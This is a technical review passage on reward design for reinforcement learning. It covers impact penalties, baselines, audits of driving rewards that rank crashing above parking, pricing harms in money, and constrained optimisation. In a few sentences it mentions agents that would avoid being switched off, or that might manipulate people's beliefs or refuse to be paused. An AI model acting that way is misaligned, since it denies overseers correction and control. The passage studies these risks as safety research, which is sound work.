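*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) moved from these tiny grid worlds to SafeLife, a game that is based on Conway's Game of Life and has billions of states. Cells live or die depending on their neighbours, so one disturbance can spread. The agent earns points for building grey cells in marked areas or for removing red ones. The reward does not depend on the fragile green patterns, and the side-effect score measures how far these end up from where they would have been without the agent.

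Choosing auxiliary goals by hand would have required designers to write a list again, so the researchers generated a goal automatically. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps. A neural network then learned to compress each view of the game into a single number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning how much of this reward it could earn after each action, then about four million more training on the task with the penalty. For most tasks, the researchers averaged results over four sets of eight random worlds, with five training runs on each.

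| Task | Reward compared with an ordinary agent | Side effects compared with an ordinary agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Build grey cells | Higher | 28% |
| Build grey cells among more green patterns | Lower | 63% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |
| Build grey cells while yellow cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |

They also trained an agent that lost points for every cell that differed from its starting state. It disturbed fewer green cells than the attainable utility preservation agent in two of the three still worlds, but earned less reward in all three. In the world with random yellow cells, it wandered about and usually earned nothing.

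The penalty reduced side effects less in new worlds. In a separate comparison on the first task, it cut them by 48 percent when the agents trained and were scored on the same eight worlds. When every run took place in a new world, the best setting cut them by 22 percent at nearly the same reward. Adding auxiliary goals lowered the average task reward, from 30.9 with one goal to 9.6 with four and 0.2 with eight. Turner and colleagues could not explain this, because more goals should have helped if the method works by protecting many goals at once. A large enough λ stopped the agent from moving.

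### Paying only for the final state

Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *All’s Well That Ends Well*, study distance-impact penalties and prove that the total penalty depends only on the agent's final impact on the environment. One can get this property by charging the agent, at each step, for the increase in its distance from the baseline and refunding any decrease. Over a run that starts at the baseline, without discounting, everything cancels except the last distance:

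(d₁ − 0) + (d₂ − d₁) + … + (d_T − d_T₋₁) = d_T

This solves the open-door problem, since the agent gets its points back by shutting the door. But if the baseline is a world where the vase on the belt breaks, the agent also gets points back by returning the vase to the belt after taking it off. It also receives no net penalty for a harm that is over by the end of the run, such as blocking a dropped kerb for ten minutes while somebody in a wheelchair waits.

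### The objections of Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, find problems with all three of the designer's choices. They think the first, the baseline, should represent a safe policy. Doing nothing is safe for a cleaning robot but not for a car on a motorway.

Krakovna and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the baseline is meant to show what happens by default, however bad, because the agent didn't cause those outcomes. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) likewise describes the baseline in this literature as a reference for measuring impact, not a standard of performance. That answers the objection for a robot that enters a room where things would go on without it, but not for a car on a winding road. As Krakovna and colleagues conceded in 2018, the car crashes whenever the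 agent does nothing, so under the stepwise baseline the agent gets no penalty for spilling the passenger's coffee. Following the road would be a better baseline, but then somebody has to write a default policy for each kind of task.

Lindner and colleagues also want a baseline that lets the agent shut the door but not put the vase back on the belt. One proposal keeps the inaction baseline and rewards the agent in every state where its task is complete. They object that a reward large enough to protect the result may also outweigh new side effects, that many tasks have no finished state, and that an agent that keeps earning reward has a reason to avoid being switched off. They suggest using a causal graph to find the consequences of reaching the goal, and forbidding the agent from undoing those consequences but no others. They leave open how to do this for tasks without a clear goal.

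Some environments are so sensitive that every action changes almost everything. Even walking across a room eventually alters the weather. Lindner and colleagues argue that the agent then either does nothing or has a penalty weight λ too small to prevent real harm. The problem gets worse as the agent gets better at prediction, because it foresees more of the changes it causes. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the agent's actions, so that chance disturbances average out. In the SafeLife world with random yellow cells, counting changed cells failed but attainable utility preservation worked well, so measuring changes in the agent's abilities seems to avoid some of the problem.

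Their most damaging example is an agent that runs a chemical plant. It earns reward for output and is penalised for each kilogram of waste it releases, so it will choose a reaction that makes a little toxic waste over one that makes a lot of oxygen. Changing the penalty weight λ doesn't help, because the plant either shuts down or may release poison. Attainable utility preservation could use auxiliary goals that reflect what people value, but the designer would then have to specify those values, with the same risk of error as before.

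Finally, the useful range of λ may be narrow, so a designer who starts high and lowers λ until the agent begins to work may go straight from an idle agent to a harmful one. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli derive λ = p/(1 − p) for a related penalty, assuming that the agent learns the true reward at each step with probability p. If p is 1 percent, λ is about 0.01. The designer then has to guess p instead of λ, and Turner and colleagues admit that choosing the baseline "remains more of an art than a science".

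### Impact penalties in 2025 and 2026

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust λ while the agent works. Their penalty copies attainable utility preservation, but replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller AI models. The penalty grows with the gap between an action's scores and those of a designated safe action. After each step,

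new λ = old λ + η × (observed harm − α)

where α is the average harm the designer will accept and η sets the speed of adjustment. They prove that average harm ends up at or below α if the safe action does no harm and a large enough λ always leads the agent to choose it.

Overman and Bayati tested this in a text adventure game with ten runs of 100 steps. The unrestricted agent had an avoidable-violation rate of 21.5 percent and an average reward of 54.0. Setting α to 10 percent reduced these to 10.9 percent and 49.0. Always taking the safest action gave a reward of 35.0. The method has to observe harm to adjust λ, which here meant checking for 13 categories of violation, such as deception and stealing. The designer therefore doesn't have to guess λ, but does have to list harms again. Overman and Bayati also warn that controlling an average protects poorly against rare catastrophes.

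Other recent work tries to penalise only changes for the worse. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the stepwise baseline but penalises only negative effects. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a multiple of an action's harm rate relative to a reference action.

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes rewarding the agent for people's ability to achieve whatever they might want, rather than penalising it for change. Its analysis suggests that such an agent would ask for confirmation before irreversible changes, but might also manipulate people's beliefs or refuse to be paused. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) extends the approach to whole populations.

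### How much of the designer's error remains

An impact penalty can keep the parcel robot out of the garden even though nobody listed the garden as a harm. Suppose the penalty uses relative reachability with γ = 1 and applies once for each loss, so ruining either the vase or the garden subtracts λ/2 from the robot's return. Where the long route is harmless, the robot spares the vase if λ is above 8. Where the long route crosses the garden, the robot takes the short route and gets the best true return, 9. Where the long route is locked, the robot still delivers the parcel if λ is below 30. Any λ between 8 and 30 therefore works in all three buildings, whereas a correct penalty on the vase alone sent the robot through the garden.

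This success depends on the vase being worth less than the garden. If the vase were worth 14, the short route would have a true return of 1 and the long route 3, but the robot would still take the short one for any λ, because both losses incur the same penalty. It would also take four extra steps to avoid crushing an empty paper cup. The designer could weight states differently, but would then be setting the size of each harm again.

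An impact penalty still misses some harms. Cars that honk all night leave every state reachable, so with γ = 1 the noise incurs no penalty. A false belief also goes unpenalised unless the designer includes beliefs in the state description. The penalty therefore covers unlisted harms only if they are lasting and the state description records them. Errors of size and measurement now occur in λ, the baseline and d, where they affect every harm at once.

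Adding an impact penalty to a list of penalties also takes care, because a listed harm can be penalised twice. If the robot loses 6 points for breaking the vase and a further λ/2 for destroying either the vase or the garden, the short route scores 9 − λ/2 and the long route 11 − λ/2, so the robot takes the long route and ruins the garden again. The designer has to leave the vase out of the impact measure. The short route then scores 9, and the robot spares the garden if λ is above 4.

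## Setting the size of each penalty

Every penalty needs a size, whether the designer lists harms one by one or penalises change in general. Watching the agent may not reveal a wrong size, as with the parcel robot, but the designer can find some wrong sizes with simple arithmetic before training begins. The designer imagines a few complete runs, adds up the return of each under the written reward, and checks the totals against what people want. Knox and colleagues developed two checks of this kind for driverless cars, and both work for other tasks.

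### Comparing two runs

People find it hard to give a drive a score, but they can often tell which of two drives is better. If everyone affected agrees that run A is worse than run B, the written reward should satisfy

G(A) < G(B)

where G is the return. A pair that breaks this rule proves the reward wrong. It doesn't measure how wrong, though the error is clearly serious if people strongly prefer B.

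Seven of the nine published driving rewards mentioned earlier broke this rule, because they ranked crashing halfway along a route above staying parked. One of the seven came with CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. As Knox and colleagues describe it, this reward gives 1 point per metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 points for a total wreck, which is equal to the reward for 0.02 mm of progress. On a 1 km route, the car that crashes has a return of 501 and the parked car has 0. The collision penalty would have to exceed 500 points to rank the parked car higher, and it would have to be larger still on a longer route.

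A penalty for standing still makes this worse. Another reward in their sample subtracts points for driving below a target speed, and under it the parked car's return was −3,711 and the crashed car's was 175. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) write in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* that a car stuck behind an obstacle may drive into it because the penalties for waiting add up to more than the penalty for the collision.

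The check also reveals when a reward function gives equal returns to outcomes that people don't value equally. Suppose one taxi service always drops its passengers off halfway, while another cancels half its trips and completes the rest. If reward is proportional to distance, both have the same average return, but Knox and colleagues would prefer to commute with the second.

Software can do some of this checking. In *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024), the designer describes the car and its reward as a formal model, and a program searches the model for runs that break a stated rule, for example that no reward may increase once the car is in an unsafe situation. The program returns any such run as a counterexample, so the designer can correct the reward before training.

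### Finding the indifference point

A reward can rank outcomes correctly and still favor a policy that takes far too much risk. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) gives an example in which a successful drive returns 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. This order is correct, but a car that crashes on one trip in ten averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it still scores higher than the parked car.

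The second check finds the level of risk at which driving and parking come out equal. Let p be the share of trips that succeed, and suppose all the others end in a crash. The indifference point is the p that solves

G(idle) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

which gives

p = (G(idle) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(crash))

In the example, p is 50/60, so driving beats parking until more than one trip in six ends in a crash.

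Accident statistics usually count distance, not trips. For every crash, the car completes p/(1 − p) successful trips, plus the half trip before the crash, so

km per collision = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length

Suppose a 10 km trip pays 100 points in proportion to distance, a parked car gets 0, crashes happen halfway, and a crash costs C points. Then G(success) is 100, G(crash) is 50 − C, and

p/(1 − p) = (C − 50)/100

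km per collision = ((C − 50)/100 + 0.5) × 10 = C/10

The car earns 10 points per kilometre, so a crash cancels the points from C/10 kilometres of driving. Even with C = 200, twice the reward for the whole trip, a car that crashes every 20 km scores as well as a parked one. To move the indifference point to one crash per million kilometres, the designer needs C = 10,000,000. If the parked car loses 50 points for idling, the indifference point for C = 200 drops from 20 km to about 12 km.

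The indifference point doesn't predict how often the trained car will crash. A skilled car under C = 200 may crash far less than once every 20 km, because it often loses few points by driving carefully. The size of the penalty matters when careful driving does lose points. Suppose the car loses 0.1 points by slowing down at a junction, and slowing down lowers the chance of a crash by one in 10,000. With C = 200, the lower risk is worth only 0.02 points, so the car doesn't slow down. It slows down only if C is above 1,000.

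Muslimani and colleagues turn comparisons like these into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. People rank pairs of runs, or pairs of mixtures such as "nine good trips and one crash", and the designer computes how the reward ranks the same pairs:

score = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the people's ranking. The score runs from −1 to 1. In the example above, people would presumably rank the parked car above the car that crashes on one trip in ten. The reward's ranking then agrees with theirs on five of the six pairs, which gives a score of 0.67.

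In a study with 11 practitioners, access to the score raised their success rate by 41 percent, where success meant choosing a reward that trained a good agent. The task was a small test world, though. The score also weights every pair equally, so a reward could score 0.99 even if its one mistake is on the pair that matters most.

### The audit of published driving rewards

Knox and colleagues applied their checks to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, published between 2017 and 2020. They studied ten in detail, usually with help from the original researchers, and could compute returns for nine. In the tenth, collisions appeared to be impossible. One of the seven that failed the first check was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

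Two of the nine put the runs in the right order, so they have indifference points.

| Task | Success | Parked | Crash | Crashes at indifference | km per collision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeTS-Drive, driving through crowds | −31.4 | −120 | about −2,342 | 1 trip in 26 | 1.02 |
| Crossing a junction | 0.8 | −1 | −10.1 | 1 trip in 6 | 0.11 |

(Knox and colleagues print −515.71 for the LeTS-Drive crash. This looks like a slip, since their formula gives about −2,342 and only that value leads to their 1.02 km.)

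For comparison, they estimated how often a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 crashes. Even under LeTS-Drive's reward, the strictest of the nine, driving still scored higher than parking at 2,000 times that crash rate. The comparison implies that such a driver travels roughly 2,000 km per collision, and requiring the same level of safety in the worked example would take a C of about 20,000.

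The comparison per kilometre is a little unfair because the two routes, about 40 and 20 metres long, consisted entirely of difficult driving, while the human figures include long stretches of easy road. But the crash rate per trip is still unacceptable, at one in every six crossings. The researchers also had to guess some speeds and route lengths, though they expect other reasonable guesses to give the same overall picture.

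The audit is now several years old. Abouelazm and colleagues reviewed later papers as well and found that most still simply add the reward terms together. The only method they found for validating rewards was the set of checks by Knox and colleagues, which they consider hard to carry out by hand in complex traffic. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers about 100 papers that use CARLA. Both reviews catalogue reward terms, but neither repeats the audit.

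The same arithmetic works on individual newer rewards, however. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) describes simulated road users that gain 1 point for reaching their goal, lose 0.75 for each collision, and can continue after a collision. An agent that hits one car and still reaches its goal scores 0.25, more than it would get by never setting off. This may matter less for simulated traffic than for a real car.

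*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives the car 25 points for arriving and deducts 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. If we count only these terms, driving scores higher on average than staying parked as long as fewer than five in eight trips end with the car hitting a pedestrian.

*Beyond Policy Support* (October 2026) avoids part of the problem by giving any 3.2-second stretch of driving that contains a collision a fixed score of −5, in place of whatever the car earned during it. Progress within the stretch therefore can't offset the crash. The designer still has to check whether −5 is a large enough penalty compared with what a clean stretch earns. These three rewards are examples, not a representative sample, so they don't show how common the error is today.

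### Penalties for a beginner

A large collision penalty can catch an agent in the inaction trap early in training, so designers have a reason to keep it small. In the worked example, a car that crashes once per kilometre loses more reward than it gains if the penalty C is above 10. If C is 10,000,000, the car must average more than a million kilometres per crash for driving to yield a net positive reward.

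Knox and colleagues reply that the penalty that suits a learner changes as the learner improves, while the true reward is part of the task and shouldn't depend on the driver's skill. They suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it in steps to its true value. For example, a car that has reached 1,000 km per crash will keep driving under any C below 10,000, so the designer can raise C to just under 10,000, train further and raise it again. If the car stops improving before C reaches its true value, it will end up parked, which is correct by the designer's own standard because the car isn't safe enough to drive.

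They also suggest starting from a policy that can already drive reasonably well. They tested neither idea with a properly sized penalty, and listed this as future work. A car at the target standard also has very few crashes to learn from, because it crashes only once in 100,000 trips.

All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had tuned their rewards by trial and error. This may explain some of the small penalties, since a team that watches an agent early in training will favour a penalty small enough to keep the agent moving.

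### Scaling the penalty by severity

Many reward functions for driving subtract the same number for every collision. Abouelazm and colleagues object that this penalizes a slow scrape as heavily as hitting a pedestrian at high speed. A designer can instead scale the penalty according to the damage, who was hit or the speed of impact.

Damage is close to what people care about, but according to Abouelazm and colleagues it is extremely hard to calculate outside a simulator. CARLA's reward used damage, but its weight of 0.00002 made the measurement irrelevant.

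A designer who scales penalties by who was hit has to compare harms. With −10 for a vehicle and −15 for a pedestrian, hitting two pedestrians incurs the same total penalty as hitting three vehicles. Another audited reward subtracts 100 for a vehicle or a pedestrian and 50 for a tree or a pole. The designer can test such numbers as before, by asking people whether they would accept the exchange.

Speed is easier to measure. LeTS-Drive subtracts 1,000 × (v² + 0.5), where v is the car's speed in metres per second. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask and colleagues (2026) use K × (1 + 0.1v), drawing the base penalty K at random between 0 and 1 to produce a variety of drivers.

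| Speed at impact | Flat penalty | Sisask and colleagues | LeTS-Drive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 m/s | 10 | 1.1K | 1,500 |
| 10 m/s | 10 | 2K | 100,500 |
| 20 m/s | 10 | 3K | 400,500 |

From walking pace to 20 m/s (72 km/h), the penalty grows 267-fold under the squared formula and less than threefold under the other. The squared formula is probably closer to the real harm because it follows the energy of the impact. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) adds 0.1v, where v is speed, to a base penalty that varies between 0 and 3, so the speed term dominates when the base is small and matters much less when it is large.

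All three formulas use the speed of the agent's own car. A car that stops across a junction and gets hit by a lorry therefore receives the smallest possible penalty. The relative speed of the two vehicles would be a better measure.

None of these penalties applies to a near miss. Abouelazm and colleagues recommend adding a term for risk, such as a penalty when the time to collision is short. In *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025), a car trained with such risk terms still crashed in 38.8 percent of its runs in dense simulated traffic, compared with 61.9 and 62.7 percent for two other versions of the reward.

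A risk term also penalises something that isn't itself a harm. Knox and colleagues recommend measuring outcomes rather than the behaviour the designer expects to produce them. In one of their examples, a penalty for changing lanes would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian acting unpredictably.

### Counting the same harm twice

If two terms of a reward penalize the same harm, the total penalty for that harm is larger than either term alone. Knox and colleagues give the example of a driving reward with one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs. A collision that damages the car incurs both. Deleting either term would leave some harm unpenalized, because the collision penalty also covers harm to people, and the repair penalty also covers wear from rough driving. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, harm to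 other objects, and repairs to the car, and then dropping the part for repairs.

Overlapping penalties are easy to miss in a long list. The reward in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) has more than a dozen terms, including a base penalty of 5 for a collision, a further penalty for acceleration during the collision, and a penalty of 5 for the end of the episode. If a collision ends the episode and the terms are added together, the total penalty for the collision is at least 10, twice the base penalty. The car also loses any reward it would have received on the rest of the trip.

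*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) proposes a systematic way to remove overlaps. The designer draws a graph of which measurements cause which others. A measurement counts as covered if it is in the reward, or if all its direct causes are covered. An algorithm then finds the least burdensome set that covers everything the designer cares about. For instance, if the repair bill depends only on the impact speed and which object was hit, a reward that includes those two can leave out the bill.

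The method assumes that the designer knows what causes the harm. It can also conflict with the advice to measure outcomes, because it may measure a cause of the harm instead of the harm itself. For example, one of the paper's tables replaces collisions with peak acceleration. This would distinguish minor collisions from severe ones, but it would also penalise an emergency stop that prevents a collision.

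### Pricing harms in money

Penalty sizes would be easier to set if every term in the reward had the same unit, and Knox and colleagues suggest money. For a self-driving car, the return would then be the expected net profit of a drive to everyone affected, including the company, pedestrians and other drivers. They knew of no driving system trained this way.

The idea requires a price for the risk of death, and governments already have one, called the value of a statistical life. It is based on what people will pay to avoid small risks. If each of 100,000 people would pay $116 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $11.6 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation used $11.6 million as its value for 2020. Its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* says the department has planned yearly updates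 for prices and incomes since 2013, so a designer would need to look up the current value. The department's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) also sets comparable values for injuries, and its *Economic Values Used in Analyses* lists travel time among the other quantities the department prices. A designer could therefore put deaths, injuries and delays on one scale.

Official prices are uncertain, but the uncertainty is much smaller than the errors in the audited rewards. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* set the main value of preventing one death at $9.1 million and required analysts to repeat their calculations with $5.2 million and $12.9 million. The highest value is about 2.5 times the lowest.

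The prices also depend on political choices. In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission issued guidance that valued a child's life at twice an adult's, and it went back to a single value in February 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*.

The indifference test also works in dollars. If each kilometre of a trip is worth $1 more than it costs, and death is the only harm counted, then a penalty of $11.6 million per death makes driving and parking equal in value at one death per 11.6 million km. Potter reports in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* that American roads had 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. That is one per 158 million km, so a car about 14 times as deadly as average traffic would have the same value as a parked one.

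This result comes from comparing the car with no trip at all, when the passenger could usually travel with a human driver, so it doesn't prove the price wrong. Compared with a human driver who provides the same trip, the car does better only if it causes fewer deaths, whatever the price of a life. A designer who uses the indifference test should therefore choose the "idle" option with care. Comparing the car with one that stays parked is a good way to find gross errors, but it sets a low standard for a car that will replace a competent driver.

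For some harms, the right penalty is not obvious. Late braking may frighten passengers even when it is safe, and Knox and colleagues suggest that whether passengers book again might be a better measure of this harm than a survey. Breaking the law can lead to fines, lost time or prison, and the collision penalty may already account for some of these consequences.

Where no price exists, Shi and Knox would ask people to choose between pairs of invented outcomes. Each answer rules out about half of the remaining possible weights. If C could be anything up to 10,000,000, ten answers would narrow it to a range of about 10,000. The number of questions grows roughly in proportion to the number of terms. Shi and Knox present only the theory, which depends on people answering consistently. People may not be able to do that when choosing between one crash per million kilometres and one per two million.

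### When the list is complete but the trade-offs are wrong

Cross and colleagues study how bad the outcome can get when a designer has listed every harm and made a mistake only in the sizes of the penalties. In their model, true value is U(a₁, …, aₙ), which rises with each of the attributes a₁, …, aₙ that people care about. The written objective V depends on the same attributes and also rises with each, but may trade them off differently. Both functions are continuous, and the set of possible outcomes is bounded.

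Call an outcome efficient if no possible outcome is better on one attribute and at least as good on all the others. Theorem 6.1 states that, for any level of true value η below the maximum, the following are equivalent:

1. Some written objective V of this kind leads an agent to an expected true value of η or less as its optimising power grows without limit.
2. Some efficient outcome has a true value of η or less.

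(Strictly, the theorem also counts outcomes that the agent can approach but not reach.) The second statement implies the first because, for any efficient outcome, we can construct a V whose only maximum is at that outcome.

Their example is an AI system that runs a restaurant on a fixed budget. Its objective includes the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Better ingredients please customers but leave money for fewer meals. Serving as many meals as possible with no customer satisfaction is efficient, because the restaurant can't raise satisfaction without serving fewer meals. By the theorem, some objective that rises with both attributes has its maximum at that point.

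V can be any increasing function, but penalties are usually combined in a weighted sum, as in this example. Let m stand for meals and q for satisfaction, and let the true value be 2q + m. Suppose the budget allows any m and q with m² + q² ≤ 100. The best outcome then has a true value of 22.4. If the designer swaps the weights and writes q + 2m, the agent chooses an outcome with a true value of 17.9, a loss of 20 percent.

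If the limit is m + q ≤ 10 instead, the agent makes the best choice, worth 20, as long as the written weight on satisfaction is larger than the weight on meals. Once the weight on meals is larger, even slightly, the agent gives up satisfaction entirely and the value falls to 10. The parcel robot's λ had a threshold of the same kind. The value lost to a wrong weight depends on the available options as well as on the size of the error.

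Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that bad objectives exist, not that a designer is likely to write one. To estimate that likelihood, they would need a probability distribution over the objectives that training might produce, which their model doesn't include. Reaching the worst possible outcome also requires an unusually shaped set of options.

The theorem is still useful for setting penalties, because the designer can look for the worst efficient outcome and decide whether it would be tolerable. For the restaurant, that outcome is a room full of dissatisfied customers. For a car, it could be the fastest possible trip with no regard for anyone on the road, so the collision penalty needs far more care than the restaurant's weights.

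## Choosing between a penalty and a limit

In the restaurant with the budget m + q ≤ 10, a tiny change in the weights moved the agent from one extreme to the other. A designer who wants something in between may find that no weight produces it. The designer can instead set a limit on the harm and let an algorithm find the weight.

### A problem that no weight solves

In a small example from *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), an agent chooses a number x between 0 and π/2. It must minimize its task cost, cos x, while keeping the harm it does, sin x, at or below a limit ε between 0 and 1. Since the cost falls as x rises, the best choice is the largest x that the limit allows, x = arcsin ε. If ε is 0.6, x is about 0.64 and the task cost is 0.8.

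Now replace the limit with a penalty, so that the agent minimises cos x + λ sin x.

| Penalty weight | Choice of x | Task cost | Harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| λ below 1 | π/2 | 0 | 1 |
| λ exactly 1 | either end | 0 or 1 | 1 or 0 |
| λ above 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With a weight λ below 1, the agent exceeds the limit, and with a weight above 1, it removes all harm but does as badly as possible on the task. At λ = 1, the right answer has a total of 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, while both extremes have a lower total of 1. Setting the derivative of the total to zero at the right answer gives λ = ε/√(1 − ε²), or 0.75 here, but the agent minimizes the total and this point is a maximum.

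The shape of the trade-off curve explains this. With harm on the horizontal axis and task cost on the vertical axis, the agent's choices form a quarter circle that bulges away from the origin. For any λ, points with the same total lie on a straight line, and the agent picks the point where the lowest such line touches the curve. On a curve that bulges this way, that point is always at one of the ends. If the curve sagged towards the origin instead, the agent would pick each point at some value of λ. As Ramirez and colleagues point out, a designer can't check the curve's shape near the limit without first solving the constrained problem.

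### The SafeLife sweep

An early experiment on SafeLife, the game with fragile cell patterns, found a similar jump in trained agents. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the game, reported that its baseline agents performed well but caused large side effects. According to *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020), the game can also supply an impact penalty at every training step. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* describes a sweep over the weight on such a penalty in three tasks. The sweep is old and provides little evidence of what current agents can do, but it shows how much the effects of the same penalty can vary from task to task.

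In pattern removal, the exact weight hardly mattered as long as it was small. Above about λ = 0.35, task performance dropped quickly. Just past that threshold, agents did worse at the task without being any safer, and at slightly higher weights side effects fell to almost nothing because the agents had given up the task. A bulging trade-off curve can't explain the results just past the threshold, since an agent that maximised its written return would not give up task points without reducing side effects, so those agents must also have learned badly.

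In pattern creation, agents could earn a moderately high reward or cause few side effects, but not both. The researchers scored them by

75 × reward + 25 × (1 − length/1000) − 200 × side effects

and every agent scored below zero, which is worse than an agent that does nothing. The 200 is itself a hand-set weight, so a more lenient scorer could have reached a different verdict.

In navigation, the agent could walk through fragile green patterns or through yellow ones that soon recover from any disturbance. Larger penalty weights tended to reduce the damage, but the agent did not learn to reliably go through the yellow cells and spare the green at any weight. A limit would probably have failed too, because the usual way to enforce one is to raise the weight.

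### How a limit finds its own weight

A constrained problem keeps the harm out of the reward:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here J_R(π) is the average task return of policy π, J_C(π) is its average harm per run, and d is the limit. The Lagrangian method turns this back into a problem that ordinary training can handle, by combining the two in one function:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ × (J_C(π) − d)

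For a fixed λ, the term λd is a constant, so the agent trains on the familiar task reward minus λ times the harm. The method then adjusts λ:

1. Start with λ = 0.
2. Train the policy with the current λ.
3. Measure the average harm.
4. Set new λ = max(0, old λ + η × (harm − d)), where η is a step size.
5. Go back to step 2.

The penalty weight rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while the agent is below it. Overman and Bayati's rule for adjusting an impact penalty works the same way.

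The parcel robot from the earlier example chooses the short route (15 points, vase broken) over a harmless long route (11 points) whenever λ is below 4. Suppose somebody replaces the vase after each breakage, and the designer allows one breakage in five trips (d = 0.2). Let η be 1.5, and let the robot find its best route in every round.

| Round | λ | Route | Harm − d | New λ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
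| 1 | 0 | Short | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | Short | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 2.4 | Short | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 3.6 | Short | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 4.8 | Long | −0.2 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 4.5 | Long | −0.2 | 4.2 |
| 7 | 4.2 | Long | −0.2 | 3.9 |
| 8 | 3.9 | Short | 0.8 | 5.1 |

After round 8 the robot takes the long route for four rounds, λ falls back to 3.9, and the cycle repeats. Over each cycle the robot breaks the vase on exactly one trip in five and averages 11.8 task points. The designer did not have to work out the threshold of 4. But λ never settles, and in any single round the robot breaks the vase on every trip or on none, so a designer who stopped training after round 8 would ship a robot that breaks it every time.

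### Random mixing and what is left of the objection

In the cosine example the agent had to choose a single x. A policy in reinforcement learning can act at random, which changes the trade-off curve. If the robot tosses a weighted coin before each trip and takes the short route one time in five, its average harm is 0.2 and its average return is 11.8. Changing the coin's weighting lets it reach any point on the straight line between the two routes. In the cosine example, mixing x = 0 and x = π/2 likewise replaces the bulge in the curve with a straight line. An agent that picks π/2 six times in ten and 0 otherwise has an average harm of 0.6 and an average task cost of 0.4, half that of the best single x with the same harm.

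Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove a general result of this kind in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*. If rewards are bounded and some policy meets every limit with room to spare, the best return within the limits equals the minimum over λ ≥ 0 of the highest L(π, λ) any policy achieves. For the robot, L is 15 − 0.8λ on the short route and 11 + 0.2λ on the long one. The larger of the two is smallest at λ = 4, where both equal 11.8, which is also the coin-tossing robot's return.

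Paternain and colleagues describe a policy by the share of time it spends on each combination of state and action, with later steps counting for less. Return and harm are both weighted sums of these shares, and blending two policies' shares in any proportion gives the shares of another policy. The curve of best achievable return against allowed harm is therefore concave. They also show that using a neural network loses little, provided it can approximate any policy closely enough.

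So for every limit that meets these conditions, there is a weight under which the right policy ties for the highest score. But maximizing that score may not produce the right policy, because other policies tie with it. At λ = 4, both of the robot's routes score 11, and so does every mixture of them, including always breaking the vase. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three places. An agent must spend at least a third of its time at each of the two outer places, and otherwise as much time as possible in the middle, where it can't stay two steps in a row. If the weights on both outer places are below 1, the agent spends half its time in the middle. If the weight on one outer place is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent moves to that place and never leaves. If both weights equal 1, every policy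 scores the same.

Ties like this are common. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains that an ordinary reinforcement learning problem always has a best policy that doesn't randomise. So when the limit requires a random policy, some non-random policy will score just as well under the right weight, even though it is wrong.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues avoid this problem by training one policy that takes λ as an input, then continuing to update λ after training. λ then tracks how far the agent has gone over its limit, so after breaking a vase, the robot makes four careful trips. They prove that the agent meets its limits in the long run with probability one. Its return falls short of the best by at most ηB²/2, where B bounds how far the constrained quantity can differ from its limit in one step. In a test with four regions to monitor, all 100 runs of 200,000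 steps met the requirements.

Some designers will not accept an agent that uses a coin flip or a debt counter to decide whether to break a vase. According to the blog post, randomisation is "just too hard to sell" in many applications, including autonomous driving, because nobody can easily explain or answer for what the agent did. Without randomisation, the trade-off curve can bulge again, and the cosine objection applies in full again. Even finding out whether any non-random policy meets the limits is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case.

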